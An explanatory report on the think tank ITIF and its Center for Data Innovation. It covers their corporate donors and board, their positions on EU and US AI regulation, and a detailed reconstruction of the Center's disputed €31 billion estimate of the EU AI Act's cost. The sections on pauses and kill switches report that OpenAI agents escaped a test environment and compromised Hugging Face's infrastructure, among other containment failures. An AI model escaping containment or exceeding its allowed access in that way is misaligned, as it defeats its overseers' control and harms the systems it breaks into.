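# Corporate funding of ITIF and the Center for Data Innovation in AI policy debates

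## What are ITIF and the Center for Data Innovation, and who pays for them?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies technology policy and presses governments to adopt its proposals. Its donors include several companies that build or supply artificial intelligence (AI), including Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and Anthropic. ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, which works on data and AI policy, has argued for light regulation of AI in the United States and Europe. In 2021 the Center estimated that the European Union's proposed AI law would cost Europe €31 billion. Critics disputed the figure, and some also allege that donors influence what ITIF publishes.

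### The two organisations

Robert D. Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and led it for two decades. It is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the US tax category for charities and educational bodies. ITIF pays no income tax on donations, its donors can deduct their gifts, and it may not campaign for or against candidates. It describes itself as independent, nonpartisan and opposed to policies that inhibit innovation. Its analysts write reports, testify before legislatures and advise officials in person.

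Every year ITIF files a Form 990, the return in which a US nonprofit reports its income, spending, board and top salaries to the tax authority. ITIF reported no lobbying in its *Form 990* (2018), which covers the year to February 2018, or in its return for the year to February 2025. A nonprofit can publish analysis that takes a side on a bill without reporting it as lobbying, because US tax law exempts nonpartisan analysis that sets out the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves.

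The Center is a younger body within ITIF. The IT History Society, which keeps a database of computing organisations, dates it to 2013. The Center for Data Innovation's *About the Center* page lists staff in Washington, London and Brussels, and identifies the Center's supporters only as corporations, charitable foundations and individuals. ITIF reported no subsidiary or related organisation in the 2018 return, so its totals include the Center's money.

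Daniel Castro, the Center's former director, now runs ITIF as a whole. He joined ITIF in 2007 and became a vice president. In September 2025, according to its *News Room*, ITIF announced that he would succeed Atkinson, who planned to retire the following April. Castro became president in May 2026, and ITIF said its board had chosen him unanimously.

### The EU AI Act

Much of the argument over ITIF's work on AI concerns the EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. The law sorts AI by what people use it for. It bans a few uses and places light duties or none on most others. Its main duties fall on "high-risk" systems, which are those used for purposes the law lists as risky, such as assessing students, screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. AI that works as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices,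 can also count. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and run a quality management system, which is a set of documented internal procedures for meeting the rules. Because the label depends on the use, the same software can be high-risk when a school grades exams with it but not when a shop recommends films with it. Any estimate of the law's cost therefore depends heavily on how many systems count as high-risk.

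### The supporters list

ITIF's *Our Supporters* page lists the donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, but not how much each gave. In July 2026 the list had 61 entries: 46 companies, nine trade associations, five foundations and one anonymous donor. The table groups them by their main business.

| Group | Entries | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Software and internet companies | 10 | Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Autodesk, Coupang, Meta, Microsoft, Uber |
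| Chip makers | 7 | Infineon, Intel, NVIDIA, Qualcomm, Samsung, Texas Instruments, TSMC |
| Other technology hardware | 4 | Boston Dynamics, Cisco, D-Wave, NEC America |
| Drug and diagnostics companies | 11 | Amgen, Astellas, Eli Lilly, Genentech, Gilead, GRAIL, Johnson & Johnson Innovative Medicine, Merck, Novartis, Pfizer, Vertex |
| Telecom and cable companies | 5 | AT&T, Charter, Comcast, T-Mobile, Verizon |
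| Media companies | 3 | NBCUniversal, Universal Music, Walt Disney |
| Other companies | 6 | Boeing, Norfolk Southern, Pitney Bowes, SpaceX, Visa, Walmart |
| Trade associations | 9 | Alliance for Automotive Innovation, Association for American Railroads, CTA, CTIA, ITIC, Motion Picture Association, NCTA, PhRMA, Semiconductor Industry Association |
| Foundations | 5 | Bauer, Bockus Brown, Nichols, Smith Richardson, Winkler |
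| Anonymous | 1 | |

Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft develop large AI models. Google is listed only as Alphabet, its parent company, so searching the page for "Google" finds nothing. OpenAI is not listed. Among the chip makers, NVIDIA designs many of the processors used to train AI models, and TSMC manufactures them.

Drug and diagnostics companies, though, are the largest group by number of entries, and their American trade association, PhRMA, is also on the list. ITIF also works on drug policy, broadband, trade, antitrust and clean energy, and a railroad such as Norfolk Southern presumably gives for reasons other than AI. The donors don't all want the same things from AI policy, either. Universal Music and Anthropic are both on the list, and Universal's publishing arm sued Anthropic in 2023 over the use of song lyrics to train its models.

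The entry "ITIC" refers to the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies that is separate from ITIF. The *Information Technology Industry Council* page on LittleSis, a public database of ties between powerful organisations, records $199,015 in donations from ITI to ITIF between 2011 and 2014. LittleSis also lists Google as a member of ITI. Member companies can fund ITIF both directly and through their ITI dues.

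### Grants with known amounts

The amounts some donors gave are public. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* page lists a 24-month grant of $100,000, awarded in November 2020. It was general support, which ITIF could spend as it chose, though the foundation mentioned ITIF's plan to hire a fellow in cybersecurity and technology policy. Hewlett had also awarded ITIF a one-year grant of $60,000 in September 2017.

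Cause IQ, a company that compiles data on nonprofits, lists larger grants for 2021. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave $299,400 for research and training on low-carbon energy, Stand Together Fellowships gave $134,000 for "education", and PhRMA gave $115,000 as a general contribution. None of these descriptions mentions AI.

The known sums come from donors like these because American foundations and trade associations, as nonprofits, must itemise their larger grants in their public returns. Companies have no such duty. Exact figures are therefore easiest to find for the donors that matter least to the dispute over AI, and adding up only the published grants would give a misleading picture of ITIF's income.

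### Income and spending

ITIF's financial totals are public through its Form 990 tax returns. The recent figures here come from the *Information Technology and Innovation* page on Civic Intelligence, a website that uses software to convert tax returns into tables. This can introduce errors, but the site's revenue and spending figures for the year to February 2018 match ITIF's filed return to the dollar.

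| Fiscal year ending February | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $8.25m | $5.26m | +$2.99m |
| 2023 | $7.57m | $7.49m | +$0.08m |
| 2024 | $6.65m | $6.76m | −$0.11m |
| 2025 | $5.80m | $6.93m | −$1.12m |

Revenue more than doubled from $3.74 million in the year to February 2018 to a peak in the year to February 2022, and has since fallen by 30 percent. The peak is a little uncertain because Cause IQ gives a lower figure for that year, $7.01 million, from a return that the tax authority received in January 2023. The higher figure used here apparently comes from a later return for the same year, which Civic Intelligence dates to January 2024. If the lower figure is right, revenue peaked a year later and has fallen by less than 30 percent.

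Nearly all of ITIF's income comes from donations. Civic Intelligence's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* page shows contributions of $6.35 million in the year to February 2024, or 96 percent of revenue. The following year, contributions were $5.25 million, or 90 percent of revenue, and most of the rest was investment income. In February 2025, ITIF had net assets of $8.64 million, more than a year's spending.

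ITIF spent $6.93 million in the year to February 2025, including $4.78 million on pay and benefits. Civic Intelligence's page on that year's return lists total pay of $648,759 for Atkinson and $341,577 for Castro. ITIF had three employees in Europe and spent $183,735 there, under 3 percent of the total. That figure excludes any time the Washington staff spent on European policy.

### What disclosure leaves out

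ITIF publishes a list of its supporters but doesn't include how much each one gave. Its public tax return reports only a total, so readers can't work out individual contributions even by combining the two documents.

The donor list does not show how much any company gives or what share of the budget comes from AI firms. If each of the 61 donors gave just $10,000, the threshold for the list, their total would be $610,000, about 12 percent of the $5.25 million in contributions for the year to February 2025, leaving $4.64 million unexplained. If the five AI developers named above gave $10,000 each and other donors gave the rest, the five would account for about 1 percent of contributions. If the other 56 donors on the list gave $10,000 each and the five developers gave the rest, the developers' share would be about 89 percent. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the list is compatible with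 either.

Even this exercise mixes two years. ITIF's fiscal year ends in February, so "the past fiscal year" on a list in July 2026 should mean the year to February 2026. The latest return with figures above covers the year before, so a company on the list may have given nothing that year.

Single gifts can far exceed the threshold. The Sloan grant was about thirty times that amount. Impala's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* page, from another nonprofit-data company, puts the largest grant ITIF received in 2024 at more than $515,000, but it does not name the donor, and the figure is best treated as an unconfirmed lead.

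The tax authority has more information about ITIF's donors than the public does. In its 2018 return, ITIF confirmed that it had to complete Schedule B, which lists a nonprofit's large contributors and the amount each gave. US law allows a charity of ITIF's type to leave those donors' names out of the public copy. ITIF can legally either publish or withhold the amounts.

ITIF cites its ratings from charity evaluators as evidence of transparency, but none of Charity Navigator's seven accountability measures concerns how much each donor gives. Charity Navigator's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* page shows full marks for fiscal year 2025 on six of them, such as having an audit committee and a policy on keeping records. ITIF scored zero on the seventh, which is whether it publishes its tax form on its website, although its supporters page has a heading for the forms and the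 2018 return is on its site.

European disclosure rules add little information about spending. The EU's Transparency Register lists organisations that try to influence EU institutions, but since September 2021 those that register as non-commercial no longer have to provide a lobbying budget, according to the *European Foundation for Democracy* page on LobbyFacts, a website that republishes data from the register. A nonprofit think tank can therefore register without disclosing its lobbying spending.

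### The board

Donors also have people on ITIF's board. One director, Shannon Kellogg, is a vice president of public policy at Amazon, an ITIF donor, and leads that work across the Americas for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. He represents Amazon on some of the questions that ITIF studies. His team's subjects include AI, data centre policy and economic regulation, according to ITIF's *Shannon Kellogg* page. The board's co-chairs are two former members of the US House of Representatives, the Republican Phil English and the Democrat Ron Kind, whose appointment ITIF (2023) announced that November.

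The treasurer is Jason Oxman, whom ITIF's *Jason Oxman* page identifies as president and chief executive of ITI. ITI is on the supporters list, and Civic Intelligence shows that ITIF paid ITI $132,000 in the year to February 2025 for personnel services and shared office space.

In the same return ITIF reported 24 voting board members and counted 23 of them as independent. On the tax form, "independent" excludes people whom the organisation employs or pays more than small sums, and people who have certain business dealings with it. A member can be a donor, or work for one, and still count as independent. The return lists directors' names without their employers, so it is not possible to tell from the return how many board members come from companies that fund ITIF.

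The board chose Castro, and its independent members review and approve the president's pay each year. ITIF also sends every director its conflict-of-interest policy annually and reminds them to report any conflicts. For its research, ITIF relies on an internal code of ethics that includes editorial independence.

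## What have they argued about regulating AI?

ITIF and its Center for Data Innovation want governments to let companies develop AI with few restrictions, and to act on specific harms when there is evidence of them. They also support a good deal of public spending and some regulation, which in the United States they want Congress to write.

### ITIF's principles

In its published principles, ITIF calls innovation "almost always a force for good" and holds that economies usually innovate most when businesses, including large corporations, compete with relatively few restrictions. It accepts regulation that serves "reasonable public interest goals", provided that the rules cost as little as possible and treat companies alike regardless of size. It also distances itself from small-government orthodoxy and wants the state to support research and skills.

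For AI, these principles put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. ITIF (2019) contrasted its "innovation principle" with the precautionary principle, under which governments hold back a new technology until its makers show that it is safe. Daniel Castro, who co-wrote the 2019 report, criticised policies that focus on "hypothetical worst-case scenarios". He later wrote a guide for drafting and judging AI rules, *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023).

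### The EU AI Act

In July 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. The Center welcomed them in *Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (2023). It wanted the administration to encourage the EU to follow the American lead and avoid "heavy-handed regulations that would unnecessarily hurt U.S. businesses", citing the proposed Act as an example. Here the Center was objecting on behalf of American companies, whereas its €31 billion estimate concerned the cost to Europe.

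The Center also argues, in *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (Castro, 2025), that existing discrimination, consumer protection and employment laws already cover much of what people call AI harm. A company that discriminates breaks the law "whether it makes those decisions using AI, Excel, or a dartboard". Castro was writing about American states, but the Act's high-risk uses include hiring and lending, where European discrimination law already applies, so by the same logic much of the high-risk list would be redundant.

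But discrimination law works poorly when the victim doesn't know what happened. A critic quoted in Euronews (2025) gave the example of a biased model that denies someone a loan without their knowledge. The Act's duties to check training data and keep documentation apply before anyone complains.

The Act also regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. In the Center's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado, the Center's associate director of AI policy, argues that such thresholds have no strong technical basis. She still prefers the EU's approach to the American ones because a developer can rebut the presumption and the European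 Commission can change the number as hardware and algorithms improve.

The EU has since delayed part of the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would postpone the duties on high-risk systems, and the European Parliament adopted the part on AI in June 2026. Castro wrote in November 2025 that the EU was "scrambling to unwind parts of its AI law" because the law "went too far, too fast". According to Euronews, the Commission said the delay was needed because member states had been slow to implement the Act and companies needed time to adapt to complex rules. Those reasons suggest that the Act is hard to apply, which is a weaker claim than Castro's.

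The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo lends some independent support to Castro's view, since Raposo also thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. But in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes more cosmetic than real and said the EU had only given itself more time. If that is right, the EU has mostly postponed its rules rather than undone them.

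### European open-source AI

ITIF (2026) announced in September that Patrick Grady, a former Center analyst, had returned from a Brussels public affairs consultancy to head its European technology work. Two weeks later he argued for open models in the Center's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet*. Fully open-source AI is free for anyone to download, study and change. Many developers release only "open-weight" models, publishing the trained parameters but withholding the training data and code.

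Grady argues that Europe is unlikely to build the best closed model. He cites an estimate that doing so would cost over €800 billion in three years, and puts Europe's share of global AI computing capacity at about 5 percent, against roughly 75 percent for the United States. Open models require less concentrated money and computing power, and European firms can adapt them to local languages and industries. They trail closed models by only about four months, and a European supply of open models would reduce dependence on Chinese ones. Grady wants the EU to start with its rules on licensing, intellectual property, liability and data.

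He also says that EU regulation makes it harder for European companies to reach the necessary scale, but his figures are for computing power and investment, so they don't show how much regulation contributes. On safety, he points out that outside researchers can inspect and test open models. But a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. Grady's colleague David Kertai had made much the same point twelve days earlier to argue against kill switches.

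### A federal ban on state AI laws

In the United States, the Center has mainly called for federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate removed it on July 1, and Castro called the vote "a major setback for U.S. leadership in AI" in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025). He said a moratorium would give Congress time to write one consistent framework, and asked Congress to reconsider the moratorium as a separate bill.

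The moratorium would have blocked most state AI laws without supplying any such federal framework, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, pointed out. Carnegie concluded that universal preemption was probably unnecessary for now. Castro answered such objections that November. He argued that advocates of regulation have no reason to compromise in Congress while they can go to whichever state already agrees with them, so preemption would force them to negotiate. But a company content with no rules would have little reason to negotiate once Congress had blocked the states.

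Castro would still let states enforce general laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection, and decide how their schools and police use AI. He would not let them regulate how developers build it. He compares this to bicycles, where states can require helmets but don't regulate the design of the bike.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must report a catastrophic safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it endangers lives. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks, secure unreleased models and maintain anonymous channels for whistleblowers.

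The Center liked much of SB 53. In *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, Omaar (2025) called incident reporting "vital to post-deployment safety" and praised the whistleblower protections. She also preferred SB 53 to SB 1047, an earlier California bill, vetoed by the governor, that would have required annual outside audits. She criticised the text of SB 53 for a revenue threshold that penalises size rather than risk and a compute threshold that misses smaller but capable models. She wrote that the provisions could have been a net gain in a federal law.

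Omaar's decisive objection to the California law was that a state had passed it. She predicted that other states would copy the idea but not the details, leaving companies with conflicting duties. She also thought the law would make it harder to reach a deal in Congress, because Republicans would treat California's provisions as the leftmost position in the debate.

New York's RAISE Act was the first test of her prediction about other states, and the result contradicted it. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the original bill with text taken almost verbatim from SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) found "minor but meaningful" differences between the two laws but "overwhelming convergence". Illinois then adopted California's definition of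 a frontier model too. The pattern may not last, because a proposed second version of the New York law would require independent audits and could limit the computing power that AI companies use (StateScoop, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026).

The Center bases its case against the RAISE Act on these general arguments. When Maldonado discussed the Act in August 2026, she criticized the compute threshold it shares with California's law. Several technology trade associations and think tanks had opposed the original bill in a joint letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, but neither ITIF nor the Center signed it.

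Castro says that a patchwork of state laws hurts small and medium-sized companies most, because large ones can afford the lawyers. That is plausible for state AI laws in general, but much less so for SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Not all supporters of free markets share the Center's view of the law. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, assesses it favourably. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the opposite complaint to Omaar's, that the law is too weak because it has no systematic way to check whether companies comply.

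### A federal law the Center supports

In June 2026 the Center largely supported the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would require transparency and incident reporting from frontier developers, protect whistleblowers, create independent verification organisations and restrict state laws for three years.

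In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, Maldonado (2026) endorsed the draft's transparency rules, licensed auditors and preemption. She wanted stronger independent reviews, a compute threshold that changes with the technology, and preemption terms that take account of states' concerns. The Center's position had shifted somewhat since 2023, when it backed voluntary commitments, and since Omaar's criticism of SB 1047 eight months earlier, although Omaar had objected to audits against "rigid safety mandates" rather than to all audits. It is hard to tell how much the Center's support for the rules depends on preemption, since the draft combines the two.

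### Defining "frontier" models

Maldonado expands on the objection to compute thresholds in her August 2026 article. The Biden administration introduced the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, so a rule designed for a handful of systems would cover hundreds.

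The threshold can also miss dangerous models. Developers now need less computing power to build a model of a given ability, and they can train a small model to imitate a large one at a fraction of the cost. Newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. Two equally capable models can therefore face different rules.

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly, in consultation with industry. Critics of the technology companies share some of her doubts. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* also faults rules based purely on computing power, but calls for mandatory audits and serious criminal and civil penalties.

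A compute threshold lets developers know which rules will apply before they start training, because they can estimate the compute they will use, whereas they can't test the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. Companies could also dispute a capability test, which they would be helping to write. The projection of 200 models overstates the burden, because one company can release many models and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for large developers. That protection for smaller companies comes from the revenue threshold, which Omaar wanted to make size-neutral.

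### Pauses and bans

Castro opposes any ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, Castro (2025) called such proposals speculative and recommended incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead. In September 2026, he returned to the subject in the Center's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about extinction and a colleague put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. By then, the chief executives of several AI companies, including Anthropic, an ITIF donor, had expressed support for slowing development.

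Castro replies that no data exist from which to calculate such a probability. For AI to cause extinction, he argues, it would have to become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection or containment, and then overcome every remaining obstacle. Researchers have shown parts of this only "in controlled settings", he writes. He adds that more capable AI could help people find vulnerabilities and test safeguards, so slowing progress might also slow safety research. He supports testing for dangerous capabilities, better containment and monitoring, stronger cybersecurity, and research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the intended goals) and interpretability (explaining how they work inside).

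But if nobody has the data to calculate a 10 percent risk, nobody can calculate a negligible one either, and the case for caution rests partly on the fact that extinction is irreversible. The description of the evidence was also out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI, a legal think tank, counts this among serious containment failures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed within weeks. This does not show that extinction is likely, but at least one step in Castro's chain has now partly occurred outside a controlled setting.

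Some of Castro's argument doesn't depend on the size of the risk. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) agree that safety need not hold back progress, and propose policies they think would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation.

### Kill switches

Two days after Castro's article, Kertai argued against mandatory shutdown powers in the Center's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem*. Two bills in Congress would have required developers to maintain a way to slow or shut down their systems, and would have let the government order its use in an emergency. One of them had just failed in the Senate. California's governor had also asked officials for recommendations that included a kill switch.

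Kertai's first concern is that hackers could attack the shutdown mechanism or send false orders. Shutdown may also be the wrong response, since an operator might do better to revoke an agent's passwords or cut its network access. The developer of an open-weight model may have no control over the copies that others run. In the Hugging Face case, four days passed before OpenAI publicly connected the intrusion to its own systems. Kertai writes that a switch might have stopped the agents, but OpenAI would still have had to revoke credentials and rebuild compromised systems. He accepts that emergency shutdown has a legitimate use, but would rather rely on developers' own controls and broader containment measures.

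Kertai's last argument, that kill-switch powers damage confidence in American AI, is his most vulnerable. He cites the Commerce Department's decision to make Anthropic suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, but the department did that without a kill-switch law. LawAI, apparently writing about the same episode, criticised the government for improvising on doubtful legal authority, with no due process for the company, and called for legislation as soon as possible. A statute could set out who may order a shutdown, on what evidence, and how the company could appeal. Without one, the government may still intervene, and foreign customers would find it even harder to predict when.

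### Two coalitions in Congress

The Center's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, which Castro wrote after the November 2026 midterm elections, describes a choice between two alliances. The first would unite progressive Democrats with populist Republicans who distrust large technology companies. He expects it to favour moratoriums on data centres, pauses in AI development, sweeping limits on children's access to AI, and heavy taxes on AI companies or a public stake in their wealth. He writes that some of these ideas "may address legitimate concerns", but that together they would constrain American companies and limit AI's economic benefits.

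He prefers a coalition of "pragmatic" members of both parties. His agenda for it includes some regulation. Data centres would pay their fair share of electricity costs and meet environmental standards. The federal government would spend more on AI safety research and support its AI standards centre. It would also promote AI in health care, education and transport, help workers move into more productive jobs, and adopt a national robotics strategy.

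Sorting policies by coalition makes it easy to reject a proposal because of who supports it. A member of Congress could back both higher safety spending and strict rules on children's chatbots, and Castro's concession about legitimate concerns implies that each idea needs separate consideration. The pragmatic coalition may be harder to assemble than he suggests. The Great American AI Act is close to what he describes, with a sponsor from each party and the Center's qualified support. Yet the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

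## Was the €31 billion estimate of the EU AI Act's cost sound?

The estimate was far too high for the law the European Commission had proposed. The Center for Data Innovation apparently took the cost of making one high-risk AI system comply and applied it to all AI investment in Europe, although the Act's main duties cover only high-risk systems. But the estimate's critics also made mistakes, and the official figures left out some costs.

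### The claims

Benjamin Mueller, then a senior policy analyst at the Center, published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* in July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the Act. He put the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. The press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the yearly cost at €10.9 billion by 2025 and said a small business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, about 40 percent of its profits. ITIF said the analysis excluded effects it considered unquantifiable, such as less investment in start-ups and entrepreneurs leaving Europe.

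News outlets put the total in their headlines. A story that ITIF reposted, *Europe's Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021), attributed the number to a think tank. PYMNTS's *EU's AI Law Will Have 'Chilling' $36B Impact, Study Says* was less cautious. The Next Web (2021) attacked the paper, partly because of the Center's ties to ITIF. Tech Monitor put the Commission's objections to Mueller and printed the replies. Its article is the fullest record of the dispute.

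### Reconstructing the calculation

Mueller worked from a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies produced for the Commission. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of meeting five requirements, on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. For an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, they put this at €29,277 a year, or 17 percent of the development cost.

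In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS inferred that Mueller had multiplied this 17 percent by all AI investment. The study's tables support this inference. Its higher forecast of AI investment in the EU totals €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17 percent of that is about €31 billion. The study also has a table of compliance costs that assumes the rules cover every AI system, and the high estimates in that table total €31.3 billion for the same five years.

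The €10.9 billion figure matches less closely, since the same table gives €11.4 billion for 2025. Mueller may have used slightly different inputs for that year. But the Commission and CEPS described the same method, and Mueller did not dispute that description in his reply to Tech Monitor, where he defended a wide definition of "high-risk".

Renda and colleagues did not treat the €31.3 billion as the cost of the Act. They assumed that 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk, which cut the total to €3.1 billion. They then subtracted the cost of requirements that companies already meet, known as the business-as-usual factor, which left €2.4 billion. Adding the cost of conformity assessments, the checks that a high-risk system must pass before sale, raised the total to €4.4 billion.

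The table scales these results to other shares of high-risk AI, using the same investment forecast for 2021 to 2025.

| Share of AI that is high-risk | Five requirements | After business-as-usual factor | With conformity assessments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Commission's low end) | €1.6bn | €1.2bn | €2.2bn |
| 10% (CEPS study) | €3.1bn | €2.4bn | €4.4bn |
| 15% (Commission's high end) | €4.7bn | €3.6bn | €6.6bn |
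| 35% (Mueller's share of the economy) | €11.0bn | €8.5bn | €15.5bn |
| 100% | €31.3bn | €24.2bn | €44.2bn |

Even with conformity assessments included, about 70 percent of AI would have to be high-risk for the cost to reach €31 billion. Mueller never argued that the share was anywhere near that high.

The estimate also depends on which of the study's forecasts is used. Under the lower one, the cost would be €13.6 billion even if the rules covered all AI. Mueller had a reason to use the higher one, because Renda and colleagues thought it more likely, but the Center's headline gave no range.

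The study's wording is partly to blame for the misreading. Its conclusion says that the total compliance cost is "roughly 17% of total AI investment cost", without limiting this to high-risk systems. DataGuidance, a legal information service, had put much the same claim in a headline in April 2021. But the study's next sentence puts the cost to the EU economy at €131 million to €345 million in 2022, under rules that cover only high-risk AI. A reader who compared the two sentences would have seen that something was wrong.

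Mueller also attributed the 17 percent to the Commission's impact assessment. Meeri Haataja and Joanna Bryson pointed out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the impact assessment and the supporting study are separate documents, and that the Commission had deliberately left some of the study's costs out of its assessment. CEPS noted that the impact assessment doesn't have the pages Mueller cited. The misattribution doesn't change the arithmetic, but it made the €31 billion look like the Commission's own finding.

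### The business-as-usual factor

The Commission also objected to the total because companies already do some of what the Act requires. A company has to make its product reasonably accurate and robust to sell it, and robustness and accuracy account for more than a third of the €29,277. Mueller told Tech Monitor that if this were true, it would undermine the need for the law. The Commission answered that safety and fundamental rights cannot depend on companies' goodwill.

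The Commission's argument is stronger, because a rule can constrain careless companies while adding very little cost for careful ones. However, the size of the factor is guesswork. Renda and colleagues ranked sectors by how intensively they use data, treated that as a measure of preparedness, and assumed that existing practice could cover at most half of the cost. The resulting discount rises from 9 percent in 2020 to 36 percent in 2025. It has little effect on the total, since dropping the factor adds only €0.7 billion over five years if 10 percent of systems are high-risk.

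### The fall in investment

The prediction that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent probably comes from the same 17 percent figure. But a cost of 17 percent doesn't necessarily reduce investment by 17 percent. If a company had a fixed budget and paid the full cost on every project, it would have about 14.5 percent less to spend on the AI itself. If only a tenth of its projects were high-risk, the reduction would be roughly 1.5 percent. The effect could be larger if some companies abandoned high-risk projects, but we can't calculate how much larger from the 17 percent figure.

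The two headline claims are also in tension, because companies that give up on a high-risk system don't pay to make it comply. A large fall in investment would therefore reduce compliance costs. Renda and colleagues make this point about small firms that choose to stay out of the regulated market.

### How much AI is high-risk?

Mueller had a stronger case when he questioned the assumption that 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk. He told Tech Monitor that the Commission had chosen the figure arbitrarily, that many of the Act's definitions were vague, and that regulators could add to the high-risk list later. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, he said the debate depended on what fraction of systems would be labeled high-risk. Renda and colleagues had themselves written that the actual proportion was unknown, and CEPS accepted that researchers could reasonably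 challenge the 10 percent figure.

But Mueller's alternative was worse. He added up the output of sectors with high-risk uses, including education, finance, health and IT, and got €3.4 trillion, or about 35 percent of the economy. As CEPS replied, the Act lists particular uses, not whole sectors. A university's timetabling software would not count as high-risk, yet Mueller's method includes the university's entire output. A sector's share of the economy is also not the same as its share of AI investment. Even if 35 percent were right, the five requirements would cost €11 billion, not €31 billion.

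A survey reported by ActuIA offers some better evidence that 10 percent was too low. Of 113 European start-ups, nearly 33 percent would classify their own system as high-risk, and another 15 percent were unsure. The respondents were interpreting a complicated law themselves, and the survey counts companies rather than money, so the result can't be applied directly to the table above. It does suggest that the Commission's range of 5 to 15 percent may be too low for start-ups. In *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, however, Meyers (2025) expected high-risk uses to be a small minority of AI applications.

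In December 2021, the Center published another argument. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) argued that the proposal defined AI so broadly that it covered most software. One of its examples is a school that uses an Excel macro to check whether applicants live in its catchment area. The macro would count as AI because it is "logic-based", and as high-risk because it helps decide admissions. This was a good objection to the draft, and it could mean that the Act would impose costs on software that the forecasts of AI investment leave out. But it doesn't support the €31 billion estimate, which is based on those forecasts. The final Act also has a narrower definition, meant to exclude software that only follows rules written by people.

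### The cost to a small firm

The €400,000 figure is better supported than CEPS acknowledged. CEPS said its study's numbers were "actually different" and that Mueller had probably added the maximum cost of setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to the €71,400 a year needed to maintain it. But Renda and colleagues add these costs themselves, and give a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees, one product and no existing quality management system.

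The Center mistakenly applied the top of that range to a smaller company. It defined a small business as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, according to Tech Monitor. The study's range for a company with 50 employees is €216,000 to €319,000, or €159,000 to €202,000 if the company already has a quality management system.

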